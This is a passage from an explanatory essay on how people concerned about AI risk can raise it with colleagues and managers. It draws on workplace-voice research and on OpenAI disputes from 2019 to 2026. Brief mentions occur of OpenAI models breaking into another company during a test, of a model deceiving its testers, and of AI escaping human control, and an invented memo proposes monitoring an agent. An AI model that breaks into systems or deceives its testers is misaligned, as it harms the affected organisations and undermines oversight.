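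If the same holds for AI, an advocate's ordinary reputation at work may matter as much as their wording. Colleagues who know someone for fixing the build and remembering birthdays have more to judge them by than the stereotype, which is all they have for a newcomer whose first five messages are about extinction. Saying "I'm not a doomer" keeps the conversation on the advocate's character, so advocates probably do better to say how likely they think a catastrophe is and why.

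### Colleagues who worry about different harms

Some of the worst friction arises between people who all think AI is dangerous. A researcher who studies biased hiring tools may take talk of extinction to mean that people losing jobs today don't matter much. If the researcher replies that extinction is science fiction, the colleague who raised it may feel accused of indulging a fantasy while others suffer. Each ranks the other's work below their own, and because both chose their work for moral reasons, both can feel judged.

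Criticising colleagues is harder when they belong to another team. FORRT's *Beyond motivated reasoning* covers research showing that people react with hostility when outsiders criticise their group, and it records one successful replication, in 2021. That experiment found an even larger effect among bystanders who didn't belong to the criticised group, so wounded pride can't fully explain the hostility. People seem to think that only a group's own members should point out its faults. An ethics team that criticises a safety team, or a safety team that criticises engineers, may therefore meet more resistance than an insider would.

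A company can also benefit when its critics quarrel. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024, warned that tech companies can weaken people who raise concerns if they "sow division" among them. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, took this to suggest that OpenAI was dividing its own ethics, safety and governance teams. Krueger was explaining her departure, so she gave only her side. People can also fall out over priorities without management causing it.

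### OpenAI, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI is the best-known example of a workplace that divided over AI, though the disagreement was also about money and control. OpenAI began in late 2015 as a nonprofit meant as a counterweight to Google. Elon Musk, one of its first co-chairs, has said he worried that Google's co-founder Larry Page was "cavalier" about AI's dangers. In 2019 the nonprofit created a company that outside investors could buy into, because it needed more money than it could raise otherwise (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). Investors and employees had to agree that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

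Dario and Daniela Amodei left in December 2020 to found Anthropic with other OpenAI staff. Goldman attributes their departure to concerns about safety. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI hired hundreds of people, many of them from product, sales and marketing. Earlier employees had mostly come from AI research or safety and had joined a noncommercial lab. Goldman suggests that some of the later trouble came from a clash between these two cultures. This is a journalist's interpretation, and someone who works in sales could hold any view about extinction.

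In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" and giving barely any further explanation. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had pushed for the dismissal. He also co-led a team working on how to control superhuman AI, which may suggest that the board acted because of AI risk, but the board did not give that as a reason.

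Hundreds of employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised a job to anyone who left, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match their pay. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part. Altman returned after five days. Sutskever and two other directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats to people who, according to Hetzner, were seen as friendlier to investors.

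This revolt is poor evidence that OpenAI's staff rejected worries about AI risk, because the board had given them no safety argument. Employees may have trusted Altman or wanted to protect their financial stakes or keep working together, and some may have joined in because their colleagues had. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible, since staff could quit without losing their livelihoods. The board's silence probably hurt its cause too, because colleagues who might have accepted a painful decision had no reasons to weigh and could easily suspect a power struggle.

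Safety played a clearer part in the departures of May 2024. Sutskever left, and Jan Leike, who led the superhuman-AI team with him, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". According to news reports that Goldman cites, OpenAI had promised their team computing power but didn't provide it. Even this dispute was partly about who had the power to decide whether scarce computers went to safety research or to products. Dozens of people still worked on safety at OpenAI afterwards, so worrying about the risk did not oblige anyone to leave.

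Disagreement about safety helped cause the departures from OpenAI in 2020 and 2024, while the crisis of November 2023 was mainly about who controlled the company and whether its staff would stay. The reporting doesn't establish whether particular advocates had pestered or lectured their colleagues, so we can't conclude from it that personal pressure divided the company. It does suggest that more tact would resolve only part of a conflict in which people's income and authority depend on the outcome.

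### When the listener has a point

Advocates could misuse these psychological explanations. If they attribute every cold response to guilt, reactance or dislike of bad news, they never have to ask whether they have been dogmatic, even though colleagues sometimes have good reason to resent the pressure.

Minson and Monin never asked vegetarians what they thought of meat-eaters, so the students who expected vegetarians to think poorly of them may have been right. Someone who wrote "preachy" might have been remembering a vegetarian who preached at them over dinner. One student commented that nobody cares what vegetarians eat as long as they don't give others grief about it, which could be defensive but is also a reasonable request.

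An advocate can look much like an evangelist to an outsider, because both warn of a catastrophe that nobody can yet observe and both think it urgent to convince the listener. Many people have learned from experience that a clever argument they can't immediately refute may still be wrong, so they habitually discount such arguments. Advocates can reply that this habit would also make people ignore a true warning. That is a good reason to ask a colleague to listen, but it doesn't entitle anyone to keep repeating the argument to a colleague who already has.

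Some advocates attribute disbelief to an emotional refusal to face the danger, and sceptics can reply that advocates enjoy feeling important. Neither claim helps establish whether AI is dangerous, and colleagues who hear their views dismissed this way will probably stop explaining them.

An advocate can partly test whether guilt and denial explain colleagues' irritation by asking those who share the worry whether they also find the advocate tiresome. If they do, guilt and denial are unlikely to be the cause.

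### Signs of damage, and repair

Nobody has tested a list of warning signs, but Wellman and colleagues asked about behaviour such as unfriendliness and pressure to keep quiet, which suggests what to look for. An advocate may get shorter replies, or stop being invited to lunch and planning meetings. Colleagues may joke about the end of the world whenever the advocate walks in, or ask the advocate only about safety, as though that were all the person knew.

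Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. A colleague with a deadline sends short replies to everybody, teams joke about people they like, and someone who gets every safety question may be the expert. A change that extends beyond AI is more worrying. If Owen used to ask Ruth's advice about databases and now asks someone else, he may be avoiding her and not just the subject of AI. It is also a bad sign when colleagues stop arguing. An advocate may take this for agreement when they have only decided that disagreeing takes too long.

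The simplest way for an advocate to find out whether they have been talking about AI too much is to ask someone who will answer honestly. Asking the whole team would put people on the spot and make the advocate the subject of another discussion.

There is little direct evidence about how to repair a damaged working relationship. The messenger experiments suggest it helps if people know the advocate means well. Boosting a colleague's self-respect before raising a criticism is less dependable, because the online replication of Monin's experiment didn't reproduce that effect. It might also come across as flattery at work.

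A specific apology is a sensible start. Ruth might tell Owen, "I called you naive last week when you'd asked me a good question. I'm sorry." She should stop there. If she adds that she only said it because the danger is so serious, she turns the apology into another argument about AI. She doesn't have to retract her view of AI, since she is apologising for how she treated him.

Afterwards, Ruth can show that she still values Owen for other reasons by asking for his help with a database or reviewing his code promptly. If she wants to be able to raise the subject again, she can ask, "If something really big happens, may I send it to you? Otherwise I'll leave it alone." He may say no. If he says yes, she has to send him only major news, not a new model release every fortnight.

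A relationship takes longer to repair when the advocate has criticised a colleague publicly or gone over their head. People who heard the criticism won't hear a private apology, so the advocate should correct anything unfair in front of them. Some relationships won't recover, especially if the colleague objects to the advocate's belief itself or the two are competing for the same budget.

### Isolation and burnout

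The World Health Organization describes burnout as the result of chronic work stress that a person has not managed successfully. Its signs are exhaustion, growing detachment from the job or cynicism about it, and a sense of getting less done. Most of the evidence on burnout among people who warn about AI comes from personal accounts, which can't show how common it is because people who are coping well have less reason to write about it.

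Those accounts describe a strain that can arise even when nobody is rude. A friend asks how work is going, and the advocate answers honestly that it looks bleak. The friend doesn't believe in the danger but can see that the advocate is unhappy, so they offer sympathy, and more of it when the answer is gloomier. Some advocates find this harder to bear than disagreement, because they wanted to talk about AI and the friend is treating their state of mind as the problem.

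None of the obvious responses works well. Changing the subject avoids an argument, but can feel like a betrayal to someone who thinks every conversation is a chance to help. Discussing policy in detail invites questions about China or commercial competition that nobody can answer in a casual conversation. Telling the friend that they are in just as much danger, and so have as much reason to act, assumes what the friend doubts and can make the conversation unpleasant.

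Feeling obliged to raise AI risk at every opportunity is probably harmful in itself. It turns lunches and birthdays into work and makes each failure to persuade feel like a personal failing. It also assumes that one more conversation would achieve much, which is doubtful because most of the experts in the earlier studies changed their minds very little.

Isolation can also make an advocate a worse judge of the evidence. An advocate whose sceptical friends have drifted away hears mainly from people who agree, and may take their agreement as proof of being right. Keeping a few friendships in which AI rarely comes up gives the advocate some rest, and those friends may be the first to mention that the advocate has become hard to talk to.

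## Taking the concern to managers and executives

A team can agree that AI is dangerous but be unable to change what its company does, because someone else sets the budget and launch dates. An employee then has to raise the concern with a manager. Researchers call this employee voice, which means voluntarily raising a concern or proposal in order to change something at work. They have mostly studied it in places like hospitals and restaurants, so their findings apply only loosely to AI companies.

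### How a concern becomes a decision

Managers hear about more problems than they can deal with. In 1993 the organisational researchers Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford described how employees compete to get managers to pay attention to an issue and act on it, a process they called issue selling. In their view, no issue is inherently important to an organisation, and what top managers work on depends partly on who makes a good case.

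To act on a warning about AI, a manager has to take it seriously, see it as the organisation's business and have a decision to make. Advocates tend to work hardest on the first. Yet a head of IT who comes to believe that AI could kill everyone still can't do much about it at work, but can decide whether an AI agent gets the password to the customer database.

Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues later asked 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital about times they had tried to interest top managers in an issue, such as patient safety or a bigger budget. The managers gave 82 accounts, including some of failures. They described three kinds of move, according to *Issue Selling in the Organization* in MIT Sloan Management Review. The first was how they presented the issue. They wrote it up like a business plan, tied it to the hospital's existing goals, and broke complicated problems into pieces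 that they introduced one at a time. The second was involving peers and superiors, formally and informally. The third concerned process, and included reading up on the issue beforehand, using official channels and judging when to press on.

Someone worried about losing control of AI could raise the concern with a bank's risk committee by asking which accounts the bank's AI agents can change. They could also involve the security engineer who would have to carry out any new rule and who may know why the last attempt failed. The same request is harder for a manager to grant later. A month before the bank signs a contract for the agents, the manager can add a condition to it, but a week after signing, the manager would have to reopen a finished deal.

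The hospital managers also relied on knowing who would object, what kind of data their superiors trusted and which problems those superiors were already struggling with. An advocate who has read a lot about AI may know none of this. For example, a researcher at a frontier lab can have a detailed view of how a model might deceive its testers without knowing who approves a release.

Successful issue sellers at the hospital toned down radical ideas and let their listeners get used to an issue slowly. Nate Soares advises nearly the opposite, because he thinks people doubt a grave warning when it comes with a mild request. The hospital managers were selling things like budget increases, which lose little when toned down, but toning down a warning about extinction may change its meaning. An advocate can partly follow both approaches by making a small request while stating the full concern, for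 example by asking for one measure and adding that it would not be enough on its own.

The hospital study records what experienced managers think works, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether it does. The managers all worked in one place and were describing past events, and someone whose proposal succeeded may well remember its timing as more deliberate than it was.

Moves also change with practice. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* follows people at a high-tech manufacturer who spent six years trying to get environmental concerns into the design of new manufacturing processes. They gradually gathered resources and adjusted their approach after earlier attempts. Their experience should encourage anyone whose first memo fails, although an advocate who expects dangerous AI within two years may feel that six years is too long.

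### Private conversations and formal channels

Most people try to judge whether anyone will listen before they raise an issue. When Dutton, Ashford and colleagues asked middle managers what made conditions favourable for raising one, the managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture.

In a private conversation, a manager can ask basic questions or change their mind without an audience, and may reveal that somebody else makes the decision. But the manager may forget the conversation. A written request leaves a record and is harder to ignore, though it may force an early answer from someone who would have agreed with more time. Talking first and writing afterwards usually makes sense, but none of the studies described here compares the two approaches.

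Being on good terms with a manager helps less than people expect. University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* reports that researchers predicted employees with strong relationships would raise challenging concerns more often and their leaders would be more receptive. "Neither was true," said Hurst, one of the researchers. An advocate who is close to their manager should prepare as carefully as one who isn't.

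Some companies also offer an anonymous channel. The safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promises that employees can anonymously report "concerns about noncompliance, with protections from retaliation". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 75% for its speak-up culture but recommended more detail. That score is for the written framework and doesn't measure whether anyone uses the channel. A channel for reporting noncompliance is also much more useful to an employee who has seen the company break a rule than to one who thinks the rule is too weak. And managers may find it hard to ask an anonymous employee follow-up questions.

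### How managers judge people who object

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) distinguishes challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. In the first of its three studies, which used data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, supportive voice was associated with better performance ratings and challenging voice with worse ones.

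That result could have more than one cause. An employee who is doing badly may have more to complain about, and a boss who already dislikes an employee may hear a harmless suggestion as a challenge. Burris therefore ran an experiment in which 45 business students and working professionals played the manager and read about an employee who spoke up in one of the two ways. They rated the challenging employee as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less inclined to adopt the idea. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a bookstore chain's new music department. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* reports that challenging voice again went with lower ratings and less support for the suggestions. The experiments were small and nobody's job was at stake, but their results were consistent with those of the first study.

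Asking a company to slow down its use of AI is challenging voice almost by definition, and a junior employee is probably penalized more for it, since junior objectors lost the most warmth in the experiments by Wellman and colleagues. An employee can soften the challenge by defending a promise the company has already made. If a lab's published safety framework requires a test before release, an employee who insists on the test is upholding company policy, even if the test delays the release by a month. Burris did not test whether managers see such a request as supportive, and a manager who badly wants the release may not. The approach also doesn't help someone who thinks the framework itself is inadequate.

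It is uncertain whether speaking up harms a career. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* notes that researchers have argued both that it helps employees and that it harms them. The paper examines performance ratings and dismissals when an employee and a manager disagree about how much the employee speaks up. Ashford is more optimistic. In the University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss*, she says that for middle managers, being able to sell issues upwards "can be a real differentiator". However, she was promoting an article on how to do it, and managers may be more grateful for a cheaper way to order supplies than for a request to postpone a product.

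### Moral arguments and business arguments

Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) argue in *The money or the morals?* that moral language works better on managers than arguments about money, especially when the speaker links it to the organisation's own values or mission. They studied social issues such as the environment, health care and poverty, and counted an attempt as successful if the manager gave the issue time, money or attention. The American Psychological Association describes their four studies in *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019).

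| Participants | What they did | Which argument did best |
|---|---|---|
| 141 working adults | Recalled raising a social issue with management | Moral, when it fitted the organisation's values |
| 88 employee–manager pairs | Employees described their argument and managers rated it | Moral, when it fitted the organisation's mission |
| 170 adults | Imagined being a supervisor and judged a proposal for green technology | Business |
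| 305 employee–manager pairs | Recalled one attempt and how the manager responded | Moral, when it fitted the organisation's values |

The paper's abstract counts all four studies as support, but in the third, the business argument worked better than the moral one. That study was the only experiment, so only there did the researchers control what the employee said. Mayer suggests, perhaps rightly, that people playing a supervisor chose what they thought a supervisor ought to care about. The other three studies also have a problem. A moral argument is easy to tie to a company's values when those values are strongly environmental, and the company's managers might have agreed to a business argument too. The research gives more support for fitting the argument to the organisation's values than for choosing a moral argument over a business one.

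Mayer also warned that moral language without that link may backfire, because it highlights how little the issue has to do with the organisation. Executives at an insurance company who hear that humanity's survival is at stake may reasonably wonder what they are supposed to do about it. If they hear instead that the company promised to keep customers' medical records safe, and that a new AI agent could alter those records unsupervised, they have a moral reason to act that they already accept.

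Unlike most employers, a frontier lab may already have a mission that addresses the advocate's worst fear. That makes moral arguments easier to raise there, though not necessarily more likely to succeed. If Jacob Coxon was right that Anthropic's staff believe no rival would act as responsibly as they do, its executives can cite that mission as a reason to keep developing AI.

Moral arguments in these studies seemed to work by making managers expect to feel guilty if they refused, not by inspiring anyone. An advocate should be a little wary of that, because people may resent someone who makes them feel guilty, and a manager could approve the request but then avoid the next meeting.

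### What engineers and responsible-AI staff report

In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues asked software engineers what ethical concerns they had and what they felt able to do about them. According to the summary in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), acting on a concern often took personal initiative to get past obstacles in the organisation. Worries about money and careers held people back. The engineers had already noticed a problem and cared about it, so more training in spotting problems would not have helped them much.

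Olson and colleagues surveyed 217 people who make software at more than 100 companies about concerns such as privacy and accessibility. About 61% felt their employer valued their opinions on ethical issues, but roughly a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed one. A manager can evidently be polite about a concern and still leave the employee unable to act on it.

Women, disabled people and people of colour reported ethical concerns more often and felt more able to deal with them, a surprising result for people with less power. The two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so it is hard to tell whether gender, race or country explains the difference. The researchers recruited all participants through a website that pays people to take surveys, so the percentages may not hold for software workers in general,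 let alone for staff at a frontier lab.

"Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns, and some companies now employ people to do it. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of this work published up to August 2025. They found that awareness had grown and that companies had made the work more routine, with more toolkits and guidelines, but that staff still lacked training and some organisations supported them much better than others.

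Their review also shows why there is so little evidence behind advice on approaching managers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers have therefore learned a lot about what frustrates responsible-AI staff, but little about which ways of approaching an executive work better than others.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is about "non-champions", people who run into these concerns in their jobs but don't want to lead the work. It cites a large body of research in which people who argued for more responsible technology often met resistance from leadership. It adds that the fast pace and the pursuit of profit discourage staff from trying. A manager may dismiss a general warning about AI by saying, as in the title, that it doesn't apply to their model, but can't easily say that about a request that names the system and the risk.

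### OpenAI and the super PAC

In 2026 OpenAI staff objected to political spending by Greg Brockman, the company's president. He and his wife Anna had promised $50 million to Leading the Future and had paid half of it, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It started in 2025 to help elect candidates friendly to the AI industry, and it campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation.

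OpenAI staff complained about the donations in February, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor report based on internal Slack messages. In May, some of them met Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, and pressed OpenAI to explain its relationship with the super PAC. An employee told Transformer that the meeting was tense (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*).

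On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement for staff. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the Brockmans support Leading the Future in a personal capacity, that OpenAI has never donated to a super PAC, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also says that groups campaigning on AI should not pass off paid campaigning as a grassroots movement (astroturfing). Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said he was happy the company had published the statement. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, was pleased to have something to show congressional staff.

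The statement only partly answered the employees' question. Transformer reported that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, but the statement doesn't mention this. The director of an affiliated group had also told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money, and OpenAI said Lehane was no longer involved.

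The argument continued on Slack for ten days after the statement. One message arguing that the donations could cause OpenAI to lose staff received 24 "agree" reactions. On 11 June Brockman told employees that he planned to give no more than the $25 million already donated. The New York Times reported the change of plan on 30 September. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) and other articles covered it the next day.

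People disagree about how much the staff had to do with it. Lovely's headline credits them with forcing Brockman to back down. Yildirim, relaying the New York Times, attributes the decision to an intense backlash, which came from well beyond the company. Brockman could have been responding to both. The order of events fits the employees' account, since he told them directly after months of complaints and ten days of argument. The Hugging Face break-in can't have been a cause, because it happened in July. But the super PAC was already unpopular outside OpenAI, and Brockman might have stopped donating anyway because of the political embarrassment.

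OpenAI also changed its position on legislation that spring. It had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, but after employees objected, it dropped that bill and backed a stronger one. Staff told Curi (*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, 2026) that they had helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives its policy. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell how much weight each deserves.

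The staff did several things that the hospital managers would have recognised. They took a specific question to one executive and kept at it for months. The message with 24 reactions also made a business argument, that OpenAI might lose people, instead of a moral one about buying elections. It is not known whether that message influenced Brockman, and 24 reactions is a small number for a company that size.

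Their request was also easy to grant. Giving up the second donation saved Brockman $25 million and delayed no products. Jan Leike's team had less success getting the scarce computing power it needed. The super PAC case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if employees asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

### Who has that kind of leverage

Curi reports that the best AI researchers are in extremely short supply, and that competition for top researchers drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers. When one of them hints at leaving, the company has to think about who would replace them and which rival would hire them. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, when Microsoft offered a job to anyone who quit.

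AI researchers have leverage because rival employers may want to hire them, but a clerk at a shipping firm has no such offer. If the clerk says that an AI purchase might make people leave, the manager may be sorry but will advertise the job. Many lecturers have secure jobs, which protects them in some ways, but a university rarely has to fear that another will hire away its whole philosophy department over an AI policy. Even the researchers' leverage may not last, because it depends on employers needing people for work that AI increasingly does.

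On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had mishandled sensitive information. Curi presents the dismissals as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate, though OpenAI described the employees' conduct as a breach of trust.

Scientists who are hard to replace can still be wrong, and a small, highly paid, unelected group of them could use the same pressure to block a sensible policy. Policymakers in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies keep changing their minds about regulation, and one person close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. An employee who is glad that researchers can overrule executives on safety might feel differently if the researchers wanted to go faster.

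Most advocates have to rely on asking for something a manager can easily grant. They can do the preparatory work themselves, find out what it would cost, and explain how everyone will know whether it worked.

### An invented example: delaying an AI agent

Suppose Ruth's software company plans to let an AI agent change the live systems its customers use, starting on 1 February. Ruth drafts a memo asking management to "take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously before going further with agents". Marta, the head of operations, could agree with the memo and still switch the agent on, because Ruth hasn't asked her to do anything specific.

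Ruth shows the draft to Owen, who still doubts the extinction argument but knows how long better monitoring would take to build. He also reminds her that the company already has a rule about changes to customers' data. Her second draft reads:

> Marta, please agree by 22 January to move the date on which the AI agent can change production systems from 1 February to 15 March. Our rules require a person to approve every change to customers' data. From 1 February the agent could make changes nobody has approved, and we have no alert to tell us if it does something outside its task. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company during a test, and OpenAI took days to notice. Our agent is doing a much more ordinary job, but at the moment we might not notice a problem any sooner. Until 15 March, the agent would work on a copy of the systems and suggest changes, and the engineer on call would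 check them and apply the good ones. We expect this to save 20 hours of engineers' time a week instead of the 30 we would save with full access, so we would lose 60 hours over the six weeks. Building the alerts will take another 80, bringing the total cost to £8,400 at £60 an hour. Owen has checked these figures. By 15 March he will have staged 20 faults. If the alerts catch all of them within five minutes, and he can cut the agent off within one minute each time, it gets access that day. If not, you decide whether to wait longer.
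>
> Ruth

Nobody has tested this memo against the first draft, but it avoids some of the problems the research identifies. Ruth is defending a company rule, so Marta may be less inclined to see her as disloyal. Because the rule exists to protect customers, Ruth can also make a moral argument based on the company's own principles. She states the cost, so Marta won't discover it later and wonder what else Ruth left out.

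The review date commits Ruth as well. Without one, Marta could suspect that six weeks will turn into six months and that no result would satisfy Ruth. Setting a date means Ruth agrees that the agent gets access if it passes, so she shouldn't propose the test unless she can accept that. She also shouldn't overstate what a pass would show. If the alerts missed 14% of faults, they would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. Nor would a pass be evidence about whether a far more capable AI might one day escape human control.

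Ruth has to decide whether to mention that larger worry. The memo doesn't need it, and Owen would probably take his name off if she put it in. But if Marta later hears that Ruth thinks AI could kill everyone, she may feel that Ruth misled her about the reason for the delay. Provided it's true, Ruth can tell Marta in person, "I worry about much bigger risks from AI as well, but I'd ask for this even if I didn't."

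Marta may offer two weeks instead of six. Ruth will answer better if she has already worked out that the alerts matter more to her than the date. She could then accept an earlier start if Owen gets enough help to finish the alerts. If Marta simply refuses, Ruth can ask what would change her mind and whether the agent could start with systems that hold no customer data.

Marta may also know of a downside to the request that Ruth missed. If the agent would install urgent security fixes within an hour, while the on-call engineers usually take two days, leaving those fixes to the engineers for six more weeks might endanger customers more than the agent would. Ruth should then narrow the request to exclude those fixes, or drop it.

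## Recruiting allies and acting as a group

Marta could refuse Ruth's memo and hear no more about it. If ten employees had signed it, she would have had to explain her refusal to much of the company. But people often want to see other names on a petition before they sign, so a petition that everyone privately supports can fail because nobody wants to be the second to sign.

### Ten colleagues, ten thresholds

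The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person in an imaginary crowd a threshold, meaning the number of others who must act before that person joins in. His best-known example was a riot, but the reasoning also applies to an office petition.

Suppose ten colleagues will each sign only after a certain number of others have, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The colleague with a threshold of 0 signs first, which is enough for the colleague with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have signed. But if the second colleague is slightly more nervous and needs two others to go first, only the first colleague signs. The table shows the effect of raising that one threshold by one.

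| Change | How many sign |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 0 becomes 1 | 0 |
| 1 becomes 2 | 1 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 5 |
| 9 becomes 10 | 9 |

Each change raises the group's average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6. A manager who received one signature would probably conclude that the staff didn't care, and a manager who received ten would think they were united, although the two groups are almost identical.

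An advocate may therefore gain more by finding someone willing to sign second than by making keen supporters keener. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, summarised in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), people compared the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. When one other person in the room answered correctly, participants gave in to the group only about a quarter as often. In the experiments by Wellman and colleagues, seniors lost less warmth for objecting, so a senior colleague may be a good choice.

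Whether colleagues sign depends on who has already signed as well as how many. Granovetter allowed for people who give more weight to their friends than to strangers. Thresholds also depend on the request, so someone who would be the second to ask for better monitoring might never sign a call to stop using AI.

A long list of names is also weaker evidence than it looks. The tenth person to sign may have agreed from the start but held back out of caution, or may have signed mainly because nine others had. Neither the manager nor the advocate should therefore count ten signatures as ten independent judgements about AI.

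The model assumes that everyone can see who has joined. Suppose a poll finds that 12 people in a team of 20 want to discuss AI risk. If the organiser emails the result to each person separately, they all learn it, but none can be sure that the others read the message. If the organiser shows it on a screen in a meeting, everyone sees the result and sees the others looking at it. The result is then common knowledge, which is more useful to people who will act only if they expect others to. It can also correct pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly think that few others share their view.

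### How big and how stubborn a minority must be

Some researchers have tried to measure critical mass, the share of a group that must adopt a position before the rest begin to follow. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues placed 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, two players saw a photograph of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't, so each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who made up about 15% to 35% of a group and always used the same alternative name.

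Minorities that reached about 25% of the group got most of the group to switch, while smaller ones won over hardly anyone. In one case, a minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than one that failed.

Five supporters may not be enough to persuade a team of 20. Centola's players had no reason to care what a face was called, and they earned more by switching as soon as enough of their partners had. An engineer gains nothing by adopting a colleague's view of extinction, and may lose a bonus if a product is late. Centola and colleagues expected the critical share to vary between settings. Their result probably applies better to habits than to beliefs. For example, if a quarter of a team always asks in design reviews how to switch a new system off, the rest may start to see the question as normal.

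A minority can also influence people who have no need to agree with it. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) showed blue slides to groups of four participants and two actors. When both actors called every slide green, 8.4% of the participants' answers were "green". That fell to 1.25% when the actors said "green" only two-thirds of the time, and it was 0.25% in groups without actors. Consistent actors had much more influence, but they still failed to change more than 90% of the answers.

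People can be consistent without repeating the same sentence. In a 1974 version of the experiment, Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki found that actors who called the slides green or green-blue depending on their brightness had some influence, while those who always said "green" or mixed the two answers at random had little. Ruth could similarly keep asking that a person approve every change to customers' data while accepting several ways of arranging it. If she asked for monitoring in March, a ban in April and a retraining budget in May, colleagues might reasonably wonder what she wanted.

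A minority's influence may also be hard to see. Wendy Wood and colleagues (1994) pooled 97 studies and found that minorities had the most effect on people's private views of related issues, and less on what people said in public. A colleague who refuses to sign anything about AI risk may still vote for a stricter test six months later. However, most of these were short laboratory studies. An advocate who assumes that silent colleagues agree also has no way to find out if that assumption is wrong.

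### Whether extremists help moderates

Advocates disagree about whether a more radical group helps or discredits the rest of its movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied the second group's aims and tactics.

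When the second group used tactics such as destroying property, participants identified more with the moderates and supported them more, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Extreme aims did not have this effect, so the finding is poor evidence that Nate Soares makes milder proposals more popular by calling for a halt to superhuman AI.

It is even worse evidence for breaking things. The participants judged organisations they had only read about, whereas a manager knows the people involved. If someone padlocks the server room to protest against AI, Marta may well decide that Ruth was part of it. The researchers also measured the participants' attitudes, not whether any policy changed. Nadia Bashir's research on stereotypes of activists also provides contrary evidence, since an article supposedly by a rally-goer made students less inclined to support the writer's cause.

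### *Pacing the Frontier*

AI company employees took a much milder approach in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

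The signers don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party.

The word "pacing" made the 2026 statement easier to sign. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading labs carried on. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the 2026 statement gained support by avoiding words like "pause" and "shutdown", asking only for preparation, and not spelling out the threat to human survival. An employee who thinks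 a slowdown would be premature can still want the means to carry one out. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed but said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary.

Soares thought the statement was progress but still "softpedaling". He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that misbehave, while signers had in mind machines that replace humanity. He would have asked for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signers. His guess is plausible, but nobody tested the two versions.

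The vagueness makes it impossible to tell from the number of signatures how many signers fear extinction. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must slow the race "to survive", while Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed but opposes stopping and looks forward to a future full of superintelligences. They both supported this request but might disagree about the next one.

### Who signed, and when

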